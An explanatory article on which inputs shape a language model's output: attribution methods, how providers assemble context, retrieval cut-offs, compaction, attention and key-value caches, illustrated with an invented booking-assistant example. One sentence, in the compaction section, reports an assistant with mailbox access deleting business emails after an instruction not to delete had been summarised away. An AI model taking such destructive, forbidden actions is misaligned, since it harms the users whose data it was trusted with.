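# Which inputs take part in a language model's output at a given step, and how far they can be identified

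## What it means for an input to take part in an output

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every item that might come next. A chat assistant or search tool uses those probabilities to build an answer by repeatedly picking one item, adding it to the text and running the model again. People who rely on such answers often want to know whether a statement came from a document the system fetched, something the user typed an hour ago, an instruction the user never saw, or nothing in the text at all. They usually say that "the model used this document", which can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

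### How a model writes an answer

The items are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model's weights turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities. These weights are numbers (about eight billion of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta) that are set in training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Anything a model can state without relying on the text comes from its weights.

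The context is the sequence of tokens the model receives at a given step. It includes the user's question and any hidden instructions from the operator, earlier turns, fetched documents, tool results, and any part of the answer the model has already written. The context window is the largest number of tokens the context can hold. The system has to drop or shorten whatever does not fit.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the probability of a complete answer as a product:

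p(Y | C, X) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | C, X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Y is the answer, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. X is the question or instruction, and C is the other material that the model receives, such as documents, worked examples or earlier dialogue. The vertical bar means "given", and the ∏ sign multiplies together one factor for each token of the answer. If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 and then, with "Berlin" in place, gives a full stop 0.8, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.72. (Papers on attribution often keep the word "context" for C alone. In the wider sense it covers everything to the right of the bar.)

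The terms y₁ … yₜ₋₁ at the end of the formula are the tokens the model has already written. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the set of inputs changes at every step. If the documents and the question total 1,000 tokens, the first token of the answer depends on those 1,000. Token 301 of the answer depends on 1,300, including the 300 the model has written. If those 300 include a wrong date, token 301 depends on that date too.

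Chance also affects the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes each token as a random draw from the probabilities the model computes for that position. Two runs on identical documents can therefore produce different tokens at some step, and their inputs differ from then on because each generated token becomes part of the input to later steps.

Strictly, each token in an answer has its own list of inputs. Researchers explaining a sentence in the middle of an answer must therefore decide how to treat the sentences before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat any unbroken run of tokens as a statement and compute its probability given the documents, the question and the response so far. This holds the earlier sentences fixed, so if a passage influenced the third sentence only through the first, the method does not attribute the third sentence to that passage.

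Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a collection for passages relevant to the question and placing them in the context before the model answers. This lets the model use private or recent material that was not in its training data. The system can log which passages it fetched, but as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *AttriBoT*, retrieval does not show which part of the enlarged context influenced the output.

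### Four claims in one phrase

A source is any part of the context that someone scores as a unit, such as a sentence, a passage or a turn in a conversation. A source is *present* if it is in the context at the given step. It is *reachable* if some path in the computation leads from it to the token the model is writing. It is *influential* if removing or changing it would change the output or the output's probability. It is *supporting* if its content backs a statement in the output, whether or not the model used it.

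A source can influence an output only if there is a path between them, and there can be a path only if the source is present. Support is independent of presence, path and influence, because it is a relation between two pieces of text and would hold even if no model existed.

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, and information moves between positions only through attention, the operation by which a position reads from other positions. In the simplest design, each position can draw on every position before it, so everything in the context is reachable. This takes a lot of computation when the context is long, so many models restrict what each position can read. With sliding-window attention, each position reads only the most recent W positions, counting itself. Later layers can relay what earlier layers gathered, so the reach grows with depth. *Thinking Outside the Box*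 (2026) gives the maximum backward distance as L(W−1) for a model of L layers, which is 31,968 positions for 32 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens. If every layer of that model has such a window, a clause at the start of a 50,000-token contract is in the context but has no path to the first word of the summary that follows it. Within the maximum distance a path exists, but how much information survives the relay has to be measured.

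Other models select which earlier tokens to attend to as they run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes a small component that scores the earlier tokens for each new token and passes only the highest-scoring ones to attention. Each layer keeps 2,048 tokens, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), and the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism. DeepSeek V4 accepts a context of a million tokens, but this kind of attention reads only 512 or 1,024 compressed entries for each token, according to *StreamIndex* (2026). A passage that isn't selected may still affect the output, because a selected token may already carry information from it. Which inputs can affect the output of such a model depends partly on the text, so nobody can work it out from the design alone.

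Most reachable inputs make little difference to the output. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and two of those sentences appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer. On summarisation and question-answering tasks, they counted a source as relevant if leaving it out changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sources was often small, even when the context was long. Influence comes in degrees, so the threshold is a choice, and a lower one would count more sources as relevant.

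A source can also influence a statement without supporting it. The simplest case is a misreading. Suppose a news article reports that a company denied a merger, and the model writes that the company confirmed it. Nothing in the context supports the model's statement, but the article still led to it, since the model would probably not have mentioned a merger otherwise.

An input can influence an output without supporting it even when nothing has been misread. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different short texts before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the logit of "Berlin" changed. The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

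| Text placed before the prompt | Change in the score of "Berlin" | Does it support "Berlin"? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | Yes |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | No |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | No |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | No |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | No |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | No, it contradicts it |

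The longer sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" nearly as much as a flat contradiction does. The sentence about Paris raises it, although it contains no information about Germany, because it works as an example of the kind of answer the prompt calls for. These figures are for one prompt, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, since the score of "Berlin" can fall by two points and still be higher than every rival's. Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect in five open models, none newer than 2024, and its size in current systems may well be different. But the case shows that a source can raise or lower an answer's score even when it contains no information about that answer.

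Conversely, a source can support a statement without influencing it. Trinh and colleagues use a question about `df.append()`, a command in the Python data library pandas. The context includes documentation that correctly states that the command works in version 1.x. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, and a method based on deletion gives the passage a low score. Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether the text of a passage contributed from whether the knowledge in it did. Deletion tests only the text, so a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew the fact.

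Models answer from memory often enough to matter, even when the retrieved passages support the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value everywhere in those passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. Across six models, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rates depend on how far the false date is from the original. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. An absurd date may itself make a model rely on what it learned in training, so the higher figures may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

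A document can fully support a sentence in a model's output even if it was not in the model's input when the model wrote that sentence. In some systems the model writes its answer first, and a separate search then looks for documents to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classes such citations as unfaithful by design.

### Contributive and corroborative attribution

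Context attribution scores the sources in the context by how much each contributed to a given statement. Researchers distinguish two kinds of attribution. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues define them, *contributive* attribution identifies the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, and *corroborative* attribution identifies the sources that support or imply it. In the merger case, a working contributive method would identify the article, and a corroborative method would identify no source. Using both methods would reveal this mismatch, which matters because Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the sources that caused it do not support it.

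The terms come from Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two research communities were using "attribution" for separate techniques. Language-processing researchers meant finding a source that supports a sentence, while researchers explaining how models behave meant tracing an output to the training examples that shaped it. The original definition of contributive attribution therefore covered only training sources and called for a comparison with a model trained without the source. An appendix sketches the version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues later studied, which compares the output with what the model would have written if the source had not been in its context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes context attribution, which concerns the effect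 of input passages on a response, from training data attribution, which concerns the effect of training examples on a model's predictions.

The two kinds of attribution need different evidence. Worledge and colleagues observe that the same sources would still corroborate a sentence if another model had produced it. Anyone with the sentence and the documents can therefore check corroboration, though they must decide how strict to be. Worledge and colleagues list exact match, valid paraphrase and logical entailment as possible standards. A page that gives the moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometres corroborates the claim that its diameter is 3,475 kilometres under logical entailment, but not under exact match. A contributive result holds for one model and one context, and finding it requires a way to run that model again or look inside it.

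Whether a source contributed also depends on what counts as a changed output. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the model would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain source, the claim has changed and the source contributed to it. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed, so the source contributed nothing if only changes in meaning count. Their example concerns training sources, but the same choice arises for sources in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method measures the probability of the original wording, so it could give a high score to a source that only determined the units.

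Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one that combines presence, support and influence. The system must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, but correct and unfaithful if the model produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached a document that agreed. Because the answer is the same in both cases, Wallat and colleagues suspect that judging faithfulness requires knowing how the model produced the answer, as well as what it cited.

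## How the input is put together before the model runs

Each time someone sends a message, software around the model builds a new context from instructions, notes, old messages and search results. The user, the developer who built the assistant and the provider whose servers run the model all influence what goes into the context, and each can see a different part of it.

Developers send requests to a provider's models through an API, an interface for programs. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both document what their APIs add to or remove from a request. The process is broadly the same for both, but they differ in details that an auditor could easily get wrong.

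### An invented example

A traveller asks a booking assistant whether she can still get her money back on her ticket to Lisbon. The assistant replies that the ticket is refundable until 12 May. Everything here is invented, including the numbers. When the model wrote the first token of that reply, its context held 3,500 tokens:

| Part of the context | Tokens | Share | Did the traveller see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
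| System prompt | 600 | 17% | No |
| Memory | 80 | 2% | Not in the conversation |
| Six earlier turns (three messages, three replies) | 1,900 | 54% | Yes |
| Three retrieved passages | 900 | 26% | No |
| The new question | 20 | 1% | Yes |

The traveller saw 1,920 of these tokens, or 55%. Two of the three passages give the date 12 May, but she saw neither, so she couldn't find the source of the date by scrolling back through the chat. In her first message, she had mentioned buying the ticket in the airline's spring sale.

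### Instructions, memory and earlier turns

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. In the example, the developer uses 600 tokens to tell the model to act as a travel assistant and to answer questions about fares only from the passages it receives. The developer can read the prompt, but users normally can't.

The model receives one unbroken sequence of tokens, so the software inserts markers that show where each message begins and its sender's role, such as system, user or assistant. The role doesn't always identify where the text came from. In the request format that Anthropic documents, the output of a database query or a file search appears in a message with the role "user", so someone who sorted a log by role would attribute text from the airline's computers to the traveller.

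Providers sometimes add text of their own to the input. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes these additions for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The API puts a tag in the system prompt giving the size of the context window, and after each tool call it adds a running count of the remaining tokens. Because the developer sends neither, even an exact copy of the developer's request differs slightly from what these models received.

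Some instructions also apply to only part of a conversation. OpenAI keeps a developer message in the history once the conversation has begun with it, but applies top-level instructions only to the request that contains them. An auditor who finds a top-level instruction in the log of the second turn can't assume that it was still in the context at the sixth. Anthropic offers reminders that stay in the developer's list of messages but add no tokens to the model's input after the next user message arrives. A log of that list would therefore contain text that was no longer in the context.

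Memory means notes kept from one conversation to the next. The travel assistant's software pastes in 80 tokens of notes, which record that the traveller lives in Leeds and prefers refundable fares. Other systems keep the notes in files for the model to open when it needs them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a tool of this kind. As the context nears a set size, the model gets a warning and can copy important material into memory files to consult later. Notes kept in files enter the context as tool results, and only if the model opens them.

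A memory note is shorter than the conversation it summarizes, and the source of the information is often the first detail dropped. "Prefers refundable fares" could be what the traveller said or what a model inferred from one booking. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) built *LMLineage*, a Lenovo system for tracing the outputs of AI agents to their inputs, partly to address the problem of memory without a traceable origin.

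The earlier turns come next. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", so the earlier messages must be supplied again for a conversation to continue. The developer's program can resend them all, or it can send the identifier of the previous response and let OpenAI's server fetch them. Either way, the model has to process the old turns, and OpenAI bills for them as input.

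The choice affects an audit more than it affects the model. A program that resends the history can change it first, by trimming a long reply or leaving out a turn, while the user's screen still shows the original. If OpenAI stores the history, the developer may have no copy. By default, OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days, but the developer can attach them to a longer-lived conversation object or turn storage off. A traveller who complains six weeks after the reply could find that nobody still has the turns that came before it.

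### Retrieval and the cut-off

Long before the traveller asks anything, the software splits the airline's documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens. In a common design, a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. When the question arrives, the software turns that into a vector too and compares it with every passage. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

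sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and d the vector of a passage. The product in the numerator is large when the two vectors point in the same direction, and dividing by their lengths caps the score at 1. The software ranks the passages by this score and pastes the top k into the context. Many systems add a keyword search, or a second model that reorders the best candidates before the final k are chosen.

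Each of these steps affects what the model can read. A badly placed split might leave "These tickets are refundable until 12 May" in one passage and the sentence naming the tickets in another. Longer passages make this less likely, but they use more of the window and bring in more unrelated text. The score measures closeness of subject and wording, not whether a passage is true or still in force, so last year's fare conditions can easily outrank this year's.

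With k set to 3, the travel assistant's search came out like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fare conditions: refunds until 12 May | 0.84 | Yes |
| 2 | Help page: refunds until 12 May | 0.82 | Yes |
| 3 | How to request a refund | 0.71 | Yes |
| 4 | Spring sale notice: refunds on sale tickets until 5 May | 0.70 | No |

Some assistants show users links to the pages they retrieved, but a link doesn't show which 300 tokens of the page the software passed to the model. The developer can see the passages themselves. Passages below the cut-off appear only in the search component's results, which the software usually discards after taking the top k.

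### Tools, files and the new question

A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software runs the function, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This may happen a dozen times before the user sees a reply, and the input gets longer each time. If the travel assistant had looked up the booking after reading the question, the result would have been another source for the date, and the traveller would probably have noticed only a short pause.

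The model also needs a description of each tool, and these descriptions take up space in the context window even when the model doesn't use the tools. Anthropic counts them towards the window along with the system prompt, messages, images and documents. A developer can declare a tool in the request but keep its description out of the input until it is needed. A logged request can therefore list more tools than the model's input included.

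A developer can attach a document by giving its web address, and the provider then fetches whatever is at that address. Anthropic gives the example of an address that always returns the latest screenshot, so the same request sent twice can produce two different inputs. If a log stores only the address, a reader can't tell from it what the model received.

The new question usually comes last. In many retrieval systems, the software places it in a template, after a line such as "Answer from the passages below" and the passages themselves. A single user message then contains the traveller's 20 tokens and 900 tokens that she never saw.

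### Reasoning from earlier turns

Many current models write out reasoning before the reply. The reply depends on this reasoning as it does on the rest of the context, but users see at most a summary. When the user asks the next question, the software either keeps this reasoning in the input or removes it.

The rule on keeping earlier reasoning in the input has changed recently. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described messages carrying over from step to step while the API discards the reasoning. A later edition limits that default to models released before GPT-5.6. Anthropic has made a similar change, and both providers now also check whether anyone has altered the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning.

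| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models that lose earlier reasoning by default | Those released before GPT-5.6 | Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 |
| Models that keep it by default | GPT-5.6 | Later Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, Fable, Mythos |
| If the developer rewrites an earlier message | From GPT-6.2, the API removes the reasoning that came after it | On Claude Fable 5.1, the API returns an error, or removes the reasoning if the developer has chosen that |
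| If the developer deletes a whole earlier message | This alone removes nothing | Same as for rewriting |
| If the conversation moves to another model | The API removes reasoning from another family or a more capable model | The API removes whatever the new model can't read |

The Fable 5.1 check applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, though Anthropic plans to enforce it for everyone on later models. Developers can change the defaults for keeping reasoning, either deliberately or by accident. According to Anthropic, if a request turns on the feature for clearing old reasoning without specifying further settings, the API keeps only the latest turn's reasoning, even on models that would otherwise keep all of it. Each response from OpenAI's models has a field that gives the mode the API used, so there is less need to guess.

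For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whoever builds the input decides whether to include earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who directly handle its open models' tokens to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, requires developers of some tool-using agents to send earlier reasoning back so that the model can continue it between tool calls.

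Suppose the travel assistant's model reasoned in an earlier turn that the traveller "probably has a flexible fare", but left this out of its reply. If the API keeps the reasoning, that guess is part of the input when the model answers the question about refunds. The traveller can't see it, and the developer may not be able to read it either. OpenAI withholds the raw text and offers a summary, and the reasoning blocks that developers pass back to Anthropic contain the full reasoning in encrypted form. The example's count of 3,500 tokens includes no earlier reasoning, on the assumption that the software removed all of it.

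### When the window fills

The travel assistant's input is far below the context limit of any current model. Anthropic's recent models have a context window of one million tokens, and most of its older ones have 200,000. An agent that reads files for hours can still fill a window of either size, and developers often cut the context well before it is full because accuracy falls as the context grows.

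The simplest way to handle an overlong input is to reject it. Anthropic's API returns an error if the input alone exceeds the window. Another way is to truncate the input, dropping the oldest material until the rest fits. *New tools for building agents*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a setting in OpenAI's API that truncates an oversized conversation automatically. *Context Management*, from the documentation of another provider, CloudBase, shows turns being removed from the earliest onward, with the latest always kept. Anthropic says that chat applications such as claude.ai can also work on this "first in, first out" basis. The user's screen may not change when this happens, so the traveller could scroll up to her remark about the spring sale and reasonably assume that the model still had it.

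Software can be more selective and delete old tool results, which are often long and useful only briefly. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing when the input passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The model's requests to the tools remain, so the context may show that the model searched for fare conditions after the conditions themselves are gone. The clearing happens on Anthropic's servers and leaves the developer's copy of the conversation complete, so an auditor reading that copy would find documents the model no longer had. However, the API's response includes the number of results cleared, and because the API clears the oldest first, an auditor who knows the settings can work out which ones were removed.

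Compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. According to *Compaction*, an AWS guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, when the input passes a threshold, the API generates a summary, stores it in a block, and continues the response from the shortened context. On later requests, the API drops everything before the block. Compaction can therefore happen partway through a response, so the first and last sentences of the same reply can come from substantially different contexts.

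A model writes the summary, and its instructions determine what the summary keeps. In Anthropic's client-side version, which runs in the developer's own program, the default prompt has the model include the task, the current state of the work, important discoveries, next steps, and anything else worth preserving, such as preferences and promises to the user. The developer can replace this prompt or use a cheaper model for the summary than the one that answers the user. Anthropic's example shortens a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The sample summary mentions that the model found three deprecated software dependencies but leaves out their names. If a later answer includes the names, the model must have read the files again or guessed. Anthropic advises against this kind of compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

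The providers differ on who can read the result. In Anthropic's client-side version, the summary is ordinary text in the message history. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and a standalone compaction request may keep some of the original messages alongside it. A developer using OpenAI's version can prove that compaction took place but may be unable to tell an investigator what the model had in place of the conversation. Anthropic also lets developers keep recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones, which its *Compaction overview* recommends when the last few turns must reach the model unchanged.

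Applied to the travel assistant, compaction might turn the six earlier turns into 200 tokens, among them:

> The traveller has a ticket to Lisbon, departing 26 May, and may need to cancel for work. The assistant has confirmed her seat and baggage allowance. She prefers short answers.

No real system would compact a context this small, but the arithmetic is the same at any size. If the software compacts the turns just before it adds the passages and the question, the context shrinks from 3,500 tokens to 1,800. The traveller wrote or read 1,920 tokens of the original context, but she has seen only about 1% of the new one, the 20 tokens of her own question. The summary also leaves out the spring sale, which came up only in a passing remark about the price. That remark didn't matter when the summary was written, and there was no reason to expect that it would later.

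Hou and colleagues mention a publicly reported incident in which an assistant with mailbox access deleted business emails after compaction had removed an instruction not to delete anything. They propose keeping the user's instructions word for word and compacting only the documents that the model seems to have stopped using. If no sentence of the output has matched a document for two completed turns, their system marks the document as unused and replaces it with a one- or two-sentence summary.

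They report that it never compacted a document still in use, in tests that included 90 turns of conversation. But the system judges use by the similarity between the text of the output and the text of the document, and when Hou and colleagues checked its choices against labelled answers from three models, it picked the right type of source for only 66% to 79% of sentences. A document can also shape an answer without resembling it, as the sentence about computers did when it lowered the score of "Berlin". A similarity test would tend to class such a document as unused. (Tracing a statement back through a summary to the original turns is a separate problem, which arises whenever a model's output becomes its later input.)

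### The passage just below the cut-off

The spring sale notice scored 0.70 and the passage above it 0.71. The notice never entered the context, so it did not affect the model's computation. But the traveller had bought her ticket in the sale. If the developer had set k to 4, the notice would have been in the context along with her remark, and the model might well have given 5 May as the deadline.

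The assistant gave the wrong date partly because the airline had published the ordinary deadline twice. The first two passages both give that date, so one of them added little. Some retrieval systems drop near-duplicates before they select the top k passages. Even with k still at 3, such a system would have dropped the help page and included the sale notice in its place.

In the earlier notation, p(Y | C, X), context attribution takes the material C as given and studies how the probability of the answer depends on the parts of C. Here it could correctly credit the date to the first two passages. But the retrieved part of C comes from a rule, R(X, D, k), which takes the question X, the document collection D and the cut-off k. Scores for passages in the first context cannot show what the cut-off did. Finding that out requires changing k, rebuilding the context and comparing the model's answers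 under R(X, D, 3) and R(X, D, 4).

The rules for truncating a conversation, deleting tool results or writing a summary can also shape an answer through what they leave out. Even a complete log of the assembled input would not include the sale notice. To test the cut-off later, an investigator would need the ranked list of candidates, or the document collection and search settings as they stood on the day the traveller asked.

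## How earlier text reaches the next token

Once the software has assembled the context, the model processes it in a forward pass, which computes probabilities for one new token. The forward pass determines which parts of the context can affect that token. A log can mislead its reader about this, because a passage can affect a token that does not attend to it at all, and can keep affecting the output after the software has deleted it.

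### One forward pass

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The travel assistant's 3,500 tokens become 3,500 vectors, one for each position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the running vector at each position. *Thinking Outside the Box* writes a layer's work at position i as two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁ … xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

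Here xᵢ is the running vector that enters the layer and xᵢ′ is the one that leaves it. Attention, the first step, brings in information from positions 1 to i. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time, so it can transform what attention brought in but can't bring in information from other positions. The MLP probably also adds some of the knowledge in the weights, since earlier research located factual associations in the MLPs of the middle layers.

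After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Anything the system prompt, the fare conditions or the traveller's first message contributes to the next token must already be in that vector.

### Attention

Within a layer, each position's running vector yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at every position up to i. The better the match, the more of that position's value it adds at position i. For all positions together, in the notation of *KeyDiff* (2025), the calculation is:

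Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and d is the length of a query or key. M, the causal mask, adds 0 to the scores of the current and earlier positions and minus infinity to those of later positions, so text can only affect what comes after it. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving weights that add up to 1.

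Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers of e are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and their total is 11.107.

| Token | Score | Weight | Weight if the third token is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | – |

Removing the third token raises the other two weights by about 10%, although their own scores haven't changed. In general, removing a token of weight *a* multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − *a*). Removing a token with a weight of 0.001 therefore changes the rest by only about 0.1%, but the change is never exactly zero, so every earlier token takes some part in the calculation in this kind of attention.

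A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.45 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) The output is 0.90. If we remove one of the first two tokens, the remaining weights become 0.818 and 0.182, and the output falls only to 0.82, even though the removed token had supplied half of the original output. The date 12 May appears in two of the travel assistant's passages, so removing one of them could have a similarly small effect.

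The first few tokens of a context often get very large weights whatever they contain. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes these tokens, known as attention sinks, as places where a model puts unneeded attention. The weights must add up to 1, so all of the attention has to be assigned even when nothing in the earlier text is useful at a position. Some newer models relax this requirement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its current model family, adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax. If that term were 1, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would get weights of 0.665 and 0.245, and the remaining 0.090 would go to no token.

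Each layer runs many of these calculations side by side, in units called heads. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, or 7,808 in all, each with its own weights. The layer then adds up the contributions, and *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) points out that after this step nobody can separate them again without tracing each one through the rest of the network. (Whether attention weights can serve as explanations at all is a question for the methods that use them.)

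### Indirect paths

In a two-layer model with a context of five positions, position 3 might give position 1 an attention weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and position 5 might give position 3 a weight of 0.9 and position 1 a weight of zero in layer 2. Information from position 1 still reaches position 5 because the vector at position 3 already contains it. If values passed through unchanged, position 1's weight at position 5 would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Someone who looked only at layer 2 would wrongly conclude that the first token played no part.

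Contributions from separate paths add up. If position 4 gave position 1 a weight of 0.5 in layer 1, and position 5 gave position 4 its remaining 0.1 in layer 2, the second path would add 0.05, for a total of 0.77. Real layers also transform the values and keep the old running vector, so these products only illustrate the principle. The number of paths grows quickly. With three layers and 1,000 positions, there are 500,500 paths from the first position to the last, counting those that stay at one position for a layer or two.

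### The key-value cache

The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors at earlier positions, so the keys and values at those positions stay the same as the model writes. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes only those of the new token. Many services also reuse the cache across requests that begin with exactly the same text.

A token's cached vectors depend on all the text before it. If the software deletes a passage from the cache but keeps the vectors that follow, those vectors still contain any information they had from the passage. The earlier rule that a source must be present to have a path to the output therefore holds only when the cache matches the text. Otherwise, a passage can influence an answer without being in the context.

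Recent experiments show that this leftover influence can be strong. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", followed by an order's status. Li then changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" and updated the cached vectors for the status but not for the later tokens. On a scale where 0 means the old decision and 1 means the decision from a fresh run with the new status, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028. Recomputing all the later vectors too raised the score to 1.

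In effect, the model had computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later positions, often at punctuation marks and line breaks. Across three models, copying correct vectors into the eight most important later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions. The result comes from one author at the company Pine AI, and mainly from short decisions built on a template. The effect was weaker when the task was only to find a value in the text. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status alone was enough, presumably because the new reasoning drew on the status directly.

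Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, found the same problem in contexts of about 5,000 tokens. In one record, an item uses alias A, and a table below gives A the value 4471 and B the value 8730. Changing the alias to B makes the correct answer 8730, but a model using the old cache still answers 4471. When the table followed immediately, recomputing the edit and the 32 tokens after it gave the new answer in 95% to 100% of cases. When the table was 250 tokens further on, this repair produced at most 9% of the shift towards the new answer that full recomputation did.

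Hiding a passage is different from deleting it and recomputing. Software can hide a passage by setting its attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does with later text. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 600 histories in which some facts changed. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. An update then names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, as the creator. A model can be asked who employs the creator now, or who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

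| Qwen3-32B's access to the old records | Correct about the earlier records | Correct about the current ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with later vectors left as they were | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Hidden, with later vectors recomputed | 44.8% | 95.7% |

With full access to the old records, the model answered 97% of the historical questions correctly. Hiding the records lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and recomputing the later vectors lowered it by another 37. Much of the information the model needed from the old records had therefore survived in the later vectors. Removing this information improved the model's answers to current questions. In most of the histories, the name in the historical answer was still visible elsewhere, so the later vectors often had to preserve only the link to that name.

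Private information can also survive this way. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a set of tests for cache reuse, placed a family name before a passage and cached only the passage. The model occasionally reproduced the name when it reused the cache. Repeating a run could therefore also depend on caches shared between requests.

When a document is described as "removed", an auditor needs to know whether the software recomputed the cached vectors for all the text after it. If it did, the document influences those vectors only through any earlier replies that repeat what it said. If the software only dropped or hid the document's own vectors, the vectors for later text can still carry its influence, so the remaining text is an incomplete record of what shaped the answer.

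### Sliding windows

Each layer of a sliding-window model extends its reach by w − 1 positions, where w is the window width, so L layers reach back at most L(w − 1) positions. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction. With two layers and a window of three, position 5 attends to position 3 in the second layer, and position 3 has already attended to position 1 in the first. Information from position 1 can therefore travel 2 × 2 = 4 positions, to position 5 but not to position 6.

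Text outside the last window but within the total reach can still affect the next token. But according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the effective reach grows much more slowly with depth than the formula suggests and is weighted towards recent tokens.

*Thinking Outside the Box* measured what gets through. Its authors kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache of five open models, gave each model a secret code early in the text, and asked it to pick the code from four candidates. Chance would give 25%. Shortly after the code's own vectors had become unavailable, the results were as follows:

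| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

In a harder version, the text first specified which marker would precede the code, and the marker and code appeared at least 512 tokens later. After the code had also left the cache, Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models scored close to chance. The two best models both have sliding windows in their published designs, but they differ from the others in many ways, so the windows may not explain their scores. The test also shows only whether a model could use the information to choose an answer, so a model that failed might still have had traces of the code in its cache.

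Many models mix window layers with full-attention layers, and a single full-attention layer is enough to reach the whole context. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, normally repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention. The experiment limited both kinds of layer to 512 positions, but in ordinary use the full-attention layers give the model a direct path to much older text.

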